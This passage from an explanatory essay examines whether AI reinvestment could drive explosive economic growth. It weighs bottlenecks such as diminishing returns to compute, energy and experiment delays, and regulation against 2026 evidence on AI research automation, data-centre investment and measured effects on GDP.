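A stronger objection is that better computers have not produced proportionally better results. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential increases in computing power led to only linear improvements. If the same were true of AI's ability to do research, a loop that bought ever more computing power would produce much smaller gains in ideas. But a linear improvement on a test can have a large economic effect if it lets a system do a whole job it previously could not. We therefore can't tell from test scores alone how much research a given amount of computing power would produce.

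### Energy, materials and experiments

At 30 percent a year, output would grow about 14-fold in a decade. If each unit of output required as much energy as now, energy supply would have to grow 14-fold too. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the data centres due for completion in the United States by 2032 would already need 183 gigawatts, enough to double the electricity consumption of the country's residential sector.

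Investment can increase the supply of energy, unlike that of land, so energy is a fixed input only if suitable sites, fuels or materials run short. Otherwise, the problem is how long power plants, mines and factories take to build. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years in turning investment into AI workers reduced growth only slightly in their model. They complain that most arguments from physical limits include no estimate of how much growth those limits would allow. An economy might expand many times over before running out of land or energy.

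Waiting for experiments would lower ψ, the returns to additional researchers, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many researchers analyse it. The estimate of 0.32 for ψ/(1−φ) already reflects some of this delay, since past research programmes had to wait for experiments too. But it comes from a period in which research effort grew by about 5 percent a year. If the number of AI researchers doubled every year, waiting could become a much larger part of research, and the figure might fall below even a fixed share of 0.1.

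Davidson thinks it less likely than not that any bottleneck of this kind would prevent 30 percent growth. He points out that some large economies have grown by 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones, that individual businesses grow by 30 percent, and that animal populations can grow faster still. None of these cases is very close to that of the world economy. A fast-growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do.

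Governments might also choose to slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI. They compare such regulation to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s until the government repealed them in the 1840s. But the largest AI systems need enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than machines small enough to smuggle.

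*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the loop with many of these limits. Investment pays for computing power and for research on chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and more work on each. This raises output, part of which is reinvested. The model makes it costly to build capacity quickly, limits energy use, and lets users add an input that never grows, such as land.

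Users choose the settings, so the model shows what different assumptions imply, not a single forecast. It leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, so additional researchers in medicine or agriculture have no effect in *GATE*, although Kremer's theory is about that effect. Any acceleration in the model comes from automation and from cheaper, better AI, so it does not depend on the historical evidence. The model also assumes that a planner invests in the way that is best for consumers, which could make the loop look stronger than it would be if investors were uncertain about AI or could not capture its benefits. Optional settings allow for both problems.

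### The loop in 2026

Companies already invest economic output in AI capacity on a large scale. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned US data centres will need investment averaging 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took.

It is less clear whether this capacity amounts to additional researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, so money can now buy a substantial amount of research work that once required hiring. But performance varies by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*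 (Udinmwen 2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs and failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

Uneven performance matters because of the Baumol effect. If every research task took equally long, and AI completed 46 percent of them instantly while people did the other 54 percent at their old pace, research would be only about 1.85 times as fast.

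Better models also help researchers who use them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people tried to make a training program run faster using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is direct evidence that progress in AI can speed up some AI research, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal.

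Inventing new methods is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to discover a training technique as good as a recently published human technique they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to draw a similar distinction between tasks whose results are easy to check and research with no clear measure of success. The feedback loop needs both new ideas and faster engineering, and so far the evidence that AI can speed up engineering is much stronger than the evidence that it can produce new ideas.

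To replace labour throughout the economy, AI also has to do ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The effect of AI on total output is still small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that data centre construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is low mainly because companies import most of the equipment. Both figures measure additional spending, not what AI produces. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, also find that AI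 has had only a small effect on productivity. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

The loop can sustain itself only if AI's output pays for more AI. Much of the money now comes from other business and from borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It is set to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the companies' combined operating cash flow.
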